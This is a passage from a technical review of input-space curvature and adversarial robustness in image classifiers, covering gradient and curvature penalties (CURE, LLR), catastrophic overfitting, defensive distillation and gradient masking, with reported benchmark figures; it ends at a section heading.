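Adversarially trained networks have low curvature, but they do not always stay linear over larger input changes than other networks. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size, up to 5, and found a median departure scale of 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, compared with 0.23 without adversarial training. Training against ℓ∞ attacks had more effect. The median rose from 0.23 to 0.46 grey levels for an allowance of 1/255 and to 0.38 for 4/255, but fell to 0.09 for 8/255. At 4/255 it rose from 0.13 to 0.42 for a ConvNeXt-T and from 0.23 to 0.77 for a ViT-S/16. All of these values are smaller than the perturbations the networks were trained to resist.

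These results are compatible with the sharp fall in curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, because the departure scale depends on the ratio of slope to curvature rather than on curvature alone. For example, a loss with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 leaves its linear regime at the same distance as a loss with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, since both slopes change by 10% over a distance of 0.01. But if the loss must rise by 0.5 to flip the prediction, the quadratic formula gives a radius of 0.23 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Across the ℓ2 family, the mean squared length of the predicted movement fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the predicted movement became some 40 times shorter. The departure scale measures the step sizes over which the derivatives are accurate, and a model can have a short one and still be robust.

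### From embeddings to the loss

Szymkowiak and colleagues studied embeddings, whereas the radius formulas concern the loss. In a classifier, a final linear layer turns the embedding into logits, and the softmax loss adds curvature. A particular logit difference can stay close to its linear prediction over a longer or shorter distance than the whole embedding does. The loss could also remain close to quadratic after it is no longer close to linear.

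For the embedding itself, their measurements rule out that last possibility at larger steps. If the embedding were exactly quadratic, its squared movement, averaged over a direction and its opposite, would exceed the linear prediction by an amount that grows with the step. The measured movement instead falls below the linear prediction, from the outset along the leading singular direction and after 4 to 20 grey levels along random ones. In those ranges, adding second derivatives at the image would make the predicted size of the movement less accurate.

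Tests on two published methods bear more directly on the loss. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear and steps 2% farther than the predicted distance to the nearest boundary. If the classifier were linear, DeepFool's first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, although the median step was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. In the median, the score difference changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. This follows the prediction fairly well, but even the smallest median shortfall, 6%, is too large for the 2% margin to make up. When the step stayed within the departure scale, it changed the label for 57% to 90% of the images.

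ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, moves every pixel by 0.357 grey levels to raise the logarithm of the largest softmax probability, computed after dividing the logits by 1,000. The change in this logarithm had the sign predicted from the gradient in at least 97.8% of the images, but in the median image it was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. The gradient therefore still gives the direction in which to move the pixels, which is mostly what an attack needs, but a radius calculation also needs the size of the change.

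A Hessian computed at an image may therefore describe the loss over a much smaller neighbourhood than the one available to the attacker. The softmax term Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J is quadratic in J, so any error in the scale of J is squared. If a perturbation of one grey level moves the logits only a fifth as far as J predicts, the term overstates the relevant curvature about 25-fold.

Published curvature estimates are hard to compare because they use different step sizes. Nguyen and colleagues used a step of 0.01 with Gaussian probes, whose length is about √d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this moves the image by 2.55 grey levels, eight times the longest median at 10% tolerance in the table above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained with a step of 1.5 along a direction of length 1. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the range they state, this changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only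 0.027 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step would be 6.9 levels, close to the 8 they allowed the attacker. A useful estimate therefore comes with its step in grey levels and is repeated at several steps, from well below 0.05 up to the size of the attack. If the results agree, the quadratic approximation is plausible over that range, but if they differ by a factor of ten, no single curvature describes the model.

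Grey levels do not apply to text, where each token has a fixed vector. The smallest change an attacker can make is to swap one token for another, which usually changes the vector by a large amount.

### Second derivatives and precision in transformers

Transformers are awkward to differentiate twice because most use FlashAttention or a similar fused kernel, a hand-written GPU routine that computes attention in small tiles without storing the full token-by-token matrix. The kernel's gradient is also hand-written, and automatic differentiation cannot differentiate it again unless someone supplies its derivative. In *RuntimeError*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reports that a Hessian-vector product for a GPT model fails for this reason. According to another thread, *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, code that ran under PyTorch 1.13 stopped working in version 2.1, and writing attention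 in ordinary matrix operations avoids the error. According to the PyTorch 2.7 documentation, users can select a "math" backend instead of the fused ones with the sdpa_kernel setting.

Ordinary operations need far more memory. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) tested a single attention layer of GPT-2 Small with a batch of four sequences on an 80 GB GPU. PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, where each full set of attention weights has 3.2 billion entries, or 13 GB in 32-bit numbers, and differentiating twice requires several matrices of that size.

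Givans and colleagues' own kernel computes the same second derivatives exactly and ran on contexts of up to 262,144 tokens. It recalculates the attention weights tile by tile and stores only two extra numbers per token between its two passes over the data. In complete models it was 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative and allowed contexts two to eight times longer. They built it for training methods that use weight curvature, but it should work equally well for input Hessians because it differentiates with respect to queries, keys and values, through which both weights and inputs affect attention.

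The softmax term needs no second derivatives. One multiplies v by J, then by diag(p) − ppᵀ, and then by Jᵀ. The last step is an ordinary backward pass, and the first is a forward-mode derivative, which carries the rate of change along v through the network together with the activations. FlashAttention's standard kernels also lack forward-mode support, but *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes a custom kernel that adds it. Alternatively, Jv can be estimated from a difference between the logits at two inputs. Using only the softmax term leaves out the logit term, which includes the curvature of attention.

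Gradient differences avoid the kernel problem because they need only ordinary gradients. They can also use less memory than double differentiation, according to the documentation of torch-secorder, a small library that offers both. However, they are sensitive to rounding error. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, almost exactly one grey level. If the software stores the image in this format, a step of 0.1 grey levels rounds back to the original pixel values in that range, and the measured curvature is zero or noise.

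Running the measurement in 32-bit numbers solves most of this but doubles the memory the model needs. Szymkowiak and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and still had to check for rounding error at the smallest steps, because the error stays the same as the step shrinks and dividing by the squared step magnifies it. For random directions, they excluded any step at which this error made up 5% or more of the measured value. This removed 0.056% of the measurements, all at steps of 0.037 grey levels or less.

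### Curvature tools for large language models

The best-developed curvature measurements for large language models are taken with respect to the weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note that most studies of the largest weight-Hessian eigenvalue stop at models of around 10 million parameters. Besides the missing kernels, they cite iterative solvers that can take hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge.

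Critical sharpness is a substitute measure of curvature that doesn't require computing the Hessian. It equals 2/η, where η is the smallest learning rate at which a step along the weight update proposed by training would raise the training loss. To find η, a search doubles or halves a starting guess until it brackets the threshold, then narrows the bracket. This takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives.

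If the loss is quadratic and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It therefore cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only when the gradient lies entirely along the top eigenvector.

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. It fell quickly early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and the next stage on curated data. They used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training and had to reconstruct the optimiser's internal state, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute values. Critical sharpness measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, so its rise is not evidence that the model became easier to attack through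 its input.

The same search would not work well on the input. The training loss eventually rises if an update goes too far, but the softmax loss at a single input may never rise. With two classes and linear logits, moving the input to lower the loss makes the model more and more confident in the correct class, so the loss keeps falling. The search never finds a threshold, even though the curvature at the starting point is positive.

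One can instead move up the gradient and compare the rise in loss with the linear prediction. If v is the gradient's direction scaled to length 1, then

vᵀHv ≈ 2(L(x + hv) − L(x) − h‖g‖)/h²

This needs one gradient and one further forward pass, so it is feasible for any model whose input gradient we can compute. In the ReLU example, a step of 0.1 gives a curvature of 79 and a predicted radius of 0.110, close to the true 0.107. The prediction is this good because the step happens to end just short of the boundary. The estimate covers only the gradient direction. Like critical sharpness, it is an average over eigenvalues, so a sharply curved direction at right angles to the gradient would not affect it.

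## Training a model to have small gradients or low curvature

Adversarially trained networks have low input-space curvature, but this could be a side effect of whatever makes them robust. To test this, researchers penalize the gradient or the curvature during training, use no adversarial examples, and then attack the trained network. Either penalty can make networks much more robust. In the experiments that come closest to separating the two effects, most of the gain is associated with the smaller gradient, and lower curvature adds a little more.

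### The gradient penalty as first-order adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input within a distance ε of each training image. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, a perturbation r changes it by about gᵀr, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the attacker picks the r that makes this product largest. Suppose g has two entries, 3 and −4. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε moves along g and raises the loss by 5ε, because 5 is the Euclidean length of g. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε moves the first input value up by ε and the second down by ε, which raises the loss by 7ε, because 7 is the sum of the absolute entries of g, or its ℓ1 norm.

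To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises

L(x) + ε‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient for ℓ2 attacks and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result. For the common recipe that trains on clean and attacked images in equal parts, the weight of the penalty is ε/2.

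The penalty is older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced a version with the squared ℓ2 norm in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation because training differentiates the loss twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez later proposed the same penalty as a defence against attacks. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with no gradient penalty matching multi-step adversarial training.

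Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order argument on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or PGD, each at many strengths. All of these methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost regardless of the training method. The choice of norm hardly mattered, since the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were nearly proportional across networks. But the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 brightness levels. Later tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of up to 8 levels, so curvature could matter far more in them.

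The same study explains why gradients are large. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights of typical size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the neuron's output changes by about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which by this rule makes an untrained network seven times as vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the rule for common ReLU networks at initialisation. They also found it in trained networks, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side, although strong PGD training weakened it. As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, which suggests a limit to what gradient penalties can achieve.

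### A cheaper penalty that also covers some curvature

A small gradient is not enough for robustness. Finlay and Oberman prove that no perturbation of size ε can succeed if

c − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖g‖

Here c is again the amount the loss must rise, and ω(ε) is the most the loss can exceed its linear prediction within distance ε. A network can therefore be vulnerable because its gradient is large, its loss is already close to the threshold, or its loss curves upwards away from the image.

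One method avoids double backpropagation by taking a short step of length h along the gradient's direction v and penalising the square of (L(x + hv) − L(x))/h. This takes two ordinary backward passes. Because the step is finite, the change in loss depends on curvature as well as slope, so the penalty also discourages upward curvature along v.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNeXt-34 trained with the penalty kept 41.3% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, compared with 1.1% for an undefended network and 54.0% for an adversarially trained one. These accuracies come from testing 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. The network's clean accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 83.7% for adversarial training, and it trained in 5 hours instead of 12. On ImageNet, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but its accuracy at 8/255 was only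 4.1%.

### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE to test whether low curvature makes a network robust. The natural target is the sum of squared eigenvalues, but estimating it with random probes would waste computation on nearly flat directions. CURE uses a single direction that tends to be sharply curved:

1. Compute the input gradient at the training image.
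2. Keep only the sign of each entry and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz.
4. Add the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, times a weight, to the training loss.

Using the gradient itself as z gave almost the same results, but they preferred its signs because they were defending against ℓ∞ attacks. They fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 epochs, increasing h from 0 to its final value over the first five. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

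| Network and test | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE thus achieves between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without using adversarial examples. On SVHN, at 12/255, its robust accuracy was 28.4%, against 33% for adversarial training. During fine-tuning, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalues resembled those of an adversarially fine-tuned network. More PGD steps barely changed the WideResNet's robust accuracy (41.1% with 100 steps), and SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarial training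 and is not just a by-product. They suggest that the remaining gap comes from higher-order effects or imperfect settings.

### Did the curvature or the gradient make the difference?

CURE penalises curvature, but this almost inevitably shrinks the gradient as well. In a two-class ReLU network, the Hessian is a multiple of ggᵀ, so the only way to lower the curvature at a given confidence is to shrink the gradient. Separating their effects requires comparing networks that differ in only one of the two.

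Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, built such networks by changing the architecture. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function,

s(x) = (1/β) ln((1 + exp(βx))/2)

which approaches ReLU when β is large and the straight line x/2 when β is small. Training learns a β for each layer and penalises large values, which pushes the network towards straight lines wherever it can afford them. They also fixed the largest stretch of every linear layer at 1 and penalised the stretch of the batch-normalisation layers. None of this penalises the input gradient directly.

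They compared ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The curvature column gives the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over test images. The last two columns give accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks.

| Training | Gradient length | Curvature | Clean | Attack of size 0.1 | Attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
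| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 77.0% | 65% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network has less than a fifth of the standard network's curvature, but it gains only 1.6 points at an attack size of 0.2. CURE has nearly the same curvature as the low-curvature network but a gradient less than half as long, and it scores 21 points higher. CURE and the plain gradient penalty score almost the same in this test. Once the gradient is small, though, cutting the curvature to a fifth adds another 4.6 points.

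The quadratic theory predicts that removing most of the curvature would help much more than it did. Taken at face value, the averages for the standard network imply that at a distance of 0.2 the slope adds at most 4 to the loss and the curvature up to 121. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the curvature at the image doesn't persist over that distance. Another is that a few extreme images may dominate the averages. The attacks were also small compared with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which permits an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so the balance could be different for the attacks on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE.

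Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. They used BlockMNIST, in which each image pairs a handwritten digit with a meaningless block. Under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, a network trained with a Hessian penalty had 0% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network. A gradient penalty gave 21% and PGD training 28%. Under an ℓ2 attack, the Hessian penalty raised accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the gradient penalty raised it to 83%. The gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy more, from 99.1% to 94.6%, compared with 98.5% for the Hessian penalty.

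### Penalising departures from a straight line

An attacker can use the whole region within ε. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore penalise the largest linearity error in that region:

γ = max |L(x + r) − L(x) − gᵀr|, over all r of size at most ε

By definition, an allowed perturbation r changes the loss by at most |gᵀr| + γ. Unlike the quadratic bound, this bound holds for any loss with a gradient at x, however the loss behaves farther away. In practice, though, computing γ requires searching for a maximum with gradient steps, which can miss it.

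Local linearity regularisation (LLR) takes a few gradient steps from a random perturbation to find the perturbation r with the largest linearity error. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus weighted penalties on that error and on |gᵀr|.

The second penalty is partly redundant. Qin and colleagues show that if the logits are close to linear within the region, |gᵀr| is at most about √(2γ/p) for the softmax loss, where p is the probability of the correct class. For p = 0.90 and γ = 0.05, the slope can then raise the loss by at most 0.33. The starting loss is 0.11 and the linearity error adds at most 0.05, so the total is about 0.49 at most. This is below ln 2, so the predicted class cannot change. The argument depends on the logits being close to linear, and the explicit gradient term did improve the results on ImageNet.

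Qin and colleagues also retrained the competing methods on the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-8 with a smooth activation function, and tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column of the table uses a multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong class separately and succeeds if any attempt works. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that trades clean accuracy against robustness. All attacks have an ℓ∞ size of 8/255.

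| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

The stronger attack cut the gap between CURE and adversarial training from 8 points to 3, mostly because the adversarially trained network had looked more robust than it was. Under the same change of attack, a published CURE model's accuracy fell only from 39.8% to 37.6%. CURE's robustness therefore seems real, though smaller than that of the other methods.

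Croce and Hein later re-tested many published defences in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. It lowered the reported robust accuracy in every case but one. In that case, its result was within 0.03 points of one from a PGD variant that needs far more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts, for which they cite Qin and colleagues.

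LLR's clearest advantage was on ImageNet. On 1,000 images, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 47.0% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR needed 2 gradient steps per image instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared, and every method scored below 8%.

### How single-step adversarial training collapses

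Adversarial training would take much less computation with one gradient step per image, as in FGSM, and to first order it would be equivalent to a gradient penalty. But single-step training lowers the loss only at the point where the step ends, and a network can achieve that by curving the loss surface instead of flattening it.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 + 8t(1 − t), where t runs from 0 at the image to 1 at the end of the full step. At t = 1 the loss is 0.1, so the model appears robust on this training example. Halfway along the step the loss is 2.1, and an attack with smaller steps easily finds that point. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at the image gives a loss of 8.1 at the end of the step, so the linearity error there is 8.

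Qin and colleagues observed errors of this size when they trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Clean accuracy stayed above 83% throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the failure.

Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen suddenly. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with FGSM from random starting points. Until the 43rd epoch, it was only slightly less robust than a network trained with a gradient penalty. By the 57th, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but less than 10% under 100-step PGD.

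Penalising the linearity error prevents this failure. With only two steps per image and no separate gradient term, LLR reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training scored zero. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a similar penalty with a scaled step size to prevent the collapse. CURE steps in nearly the same direction as FGSM but penalises changes in the gradient along the step, so a loss that rises and then falls would incur a large penalty.

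### A gradient penalty on a modern vision transformer

For years gradient penalties did poorly on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that the activation function was the cause, not the penalty. They trained a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations, using double backpropagation with the ℓ1 norm, which matches ℓ∞ attacks. Both robust networks in the table started from a pretrained model and trained for 100 passes through ImageNet.

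| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty took 63% of the time per batch. It nearly matched adversarial training against small perturbations and fell behind as the perturbations grew, as expected of a first-order method. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

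To test the role of the activation function, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU and trained each version both ways. The figures are again for perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
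| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU gained 23 points with the gradient penalty but only 1 point with adversarial training, because double backpropagation ignores the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient and its updates can therefore fail to reduce the penalty. The low clean accuracy shows that training itself failed. However, Finlay and Oberman successfully trained ReLU networks with a finite-difference penalty, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so with double backpropagation at lower penalty strengths. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report similar failures on smooth networks with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate.

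They also measured curvature at the clean images, where the two robust Swin-Bs were nearly identical. Both had an average gradient length of 0.31, and their average curvature was 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the normal network. Yet the two robust networks differ by 4.5 points under AutoAttack, a gap that someone who knew only these averages would not have predicted.

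The two networks differ away from the clean images. Along the path of a 5-step PGD attack, both the gradient and the curvature relative to the gradient rose faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty. Its average linearity error over random perturbations of up to 4/255 was also more than twice as large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network overfits to clean images, becoming flat where training applied the penalty but less flat nearby. Applying the penalty at adversarial inputs instead closed the gap, giving 56.5%, but training then again needs the extra computation to find those inputs.

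A further experiment trained a Swin-B so that the gradient of a likely class's logit lined up with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's length. This network kept 35.0% accuracy at 4/255. The training may have shortened the gradient indirectly, so the result doesn't prove that direction matters on its own, but it does show that a network can gain robustness without a penalty on gradient length.

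### What robust models use

Adversarial training was still the standard for robust ImageNet classifiers in 2024. The best model in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison was an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of the same transformer, with 78.5% clean accuracy and 59.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The main advantage of gradient and curvature penalties over adversarial training has been faster training, but curvature penalties are not always faster. In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, CURE took as long per pass as adversarial training with three PGD steps, about five times as long as ordinary training.

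Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, also object to the computation that explicit curvature penalties require. They say that training with these penalties takes about four times as long as standard training, and they consider the penalties hard to scale. They propose a higher learning rate instead. Large weight updates make sharp minima unstable, and under certain assumptions the resulting flatness in the weights carries over to the input, lowering the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The assumptions include a smooth loss, training close to convergence, and a condition on how the layers' signals scale with the learning rate.

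They tested the idea on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, using Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The higher learning rate added almost no computation. But they measured robustness by how little an attack can change an attribution map, which marks the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. A stable map doesn't guarantee a stable prediction, because a steep, perfectly linear loss has the same gradient everywhere and is still easy to attack.

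## Checking a low curvature reading against attacks

Suppose the correct class's logit in a two-class model exceeds the other by m, and m falls by 1 for every unit the input moves towards the decision boundary. An input with m = 2 is therefore 2 units from the boundary. Multiplying both logits by a positive constant s changes the softmax loss to log(1 + exp(−s·m)) but doesn't change the ranking of the classes or move the boundary. The table gives the curvature at this input and the radius that the quadratic formula predicts from it.

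| s | Probability of the correct class | Curvature | Predicted radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.071 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.001 | 35 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,600 | 2 |

Raising s from 1 to 10 lowers the curvature by a factor of about 500,000 without making the model more robust. The curvature falls because the factor p(1 − p) in the softmax term shrinks exponentially as s grows, while the squared gradient of the lead grows only as s². Dividing the lead by the length of its gradient would give the correct distance of 2 in every row, because s cancels.

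A failed attack may not confirm that a model with low measured curvature is robust, because saturation can cause both the low curvature and the failure. Saturation lowers the curvature and also shrinks the gradient, which most attacks follow.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, enlarged the logits of real networks in much this way. In the procedure described in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), the defender trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant T, the temperature. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels, and deploys it with T set back to 1. The second network has learned to produce logits that give sensible probabilities after division by T, so without the division they are about T times too large. *Adversarial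 Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains this with the example of T = 100. Deployment at T = 1 therefore corresponds to s = T in the table.

According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), defensive distillation at first defeated every known attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke it with three minor changes to a standard attack, one of which was to shrink the inputs to the softmax. They could then make the network classify 96.4% of handwritten digit images as a class they chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by building adversarial examples on a substitute model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists such an attack among those that succeeded.

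Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are too uninformative for gradient-based attacks to succeed, even though adversarial examples still exist. Many later defences turned out to depend on it, so *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) tests its networks with AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier. Masking can also arise by accident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that text classifiers with badly miscalibrated confidence seem robust because their gradients misdirect the attack's search. Adjusting the temperature at test time removed the apparent gain, and the paper recommends this step for every robustness evaluation.

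### Scaling the logits of trained networks

The earlier example of a network with its last-layer weights multiplied by 50 comes from experiments by Walter and colleagues on trained image networks. They measured relative sharpness, which uses the curvature of the loss in the last layer's weights W. For a single input it has the closed form

relative sharpness = ‖W‖² ‖φ‖² Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where φ is the feature vector that enters the last layer. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the sum is 0.49. If W becomes ten times larger, ‖W‖² grows by a factor of 100, but the sum falls to 0.00009, so relative sharpness falls by a factor of 54. Multiplying by a higher power of ‖W‖ would not solve the problem, since the exponential decline eventually outweighs any power. Nor is the problem specific to the softmax loss. Walter and colleagues prove that the weight Hessian also vanishes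 at confident correct predictions for two other common losses, the Brier score and the focal loss. Their proof does not cover label smoothing, which discourages full confidence.

In the first test, they attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 25 very small steps, up to an ℓ2 size of 0.025. The network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly. They then measured the loss along the same paths with the last layer's weights multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 50. The larger the factor, the less the loss rose, and at the largest factors it hardly rose for most images. When an image had an adversarial example on the path, the loss stayed flat and then rose sharply.

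The distance to this take-off point was longer for clean images with lower relative sharpness, which supports a link between flatness and stability near the image. But the link was weaker on CIFAR-100, and Walter and colleagues did not hold confidence fixed. The network is confident on most images with low sharpness, and images it classifies confidently also tend to lie farther from the boundary.

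A second test used PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. As the scaling factor rose from 1 to 100, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, the same as accuracy on clean images. But the adversarial examples found at a factor of 1 fooled every scaled version of the network. Someone who relied only on curvature and PGD would have measured a flat loss and wrongly concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust.

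Walter and colleagues interpret the failed attacks as a sign that flatness in the last layer carries back to the input, but rounding is a likelier explanation. Low curvature alone doesn't stop PGD, which needs only one step to defeat a model whose loss is steep and perfectly linear. A tiny gradient doesn't stop it either, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But in the two-class example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the wrong class's probability to exactly zero once s reaches about 50, which makes the computed gradient zero too.

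### What the sharpness bound covers

The same paper derives a bound on how much the loss can rise when the input moves by δ:

rise in loss ≤ (K²κ/2ρ²)δ² + (CDK⁶/24ρ³)δ³

Here κ is relative sharpness, K is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features, ρ is the shortest length a feature vector can have, and C and D are the numbers of classes and features. Because of the cubic term, the guaranteed radius stays finite even when κ is zero. With κ at zero, 10 classes, 512 features, ρ = 1 and an allowed rise of 0.69, the bound gives a radius of 0.15 if K is 1 and 0.0015 if K is 10. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a practical guarantee, and Opazo's counterexample shows that the bound can fail because it leaves out the slope.

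Relative sharpness is also a poor measure for comparing networks. Walter and colleagues repeated the first test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with an attack 20 times larger, and found the same pattern. This network's predictions were stable over distances about 20 times longer than the ordinary network's, but the trace of its weight Hessian was higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the network's lower confidence.

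In a ReLU network, the input Hessian contains the same matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, as the Hessian of the last-layer weights, so input-space curvature also shrinks when the logits grow. But input-space curvature depends on the Jacobian J instead of the length of the feature vector, and J can change along an attack path. A flat last layer therefore doesn't show that J is small. Walter and colleagues measure only the last layer because the curvature of a ReLU network comes from its output, and they note that this does not hold for transformers.

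### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

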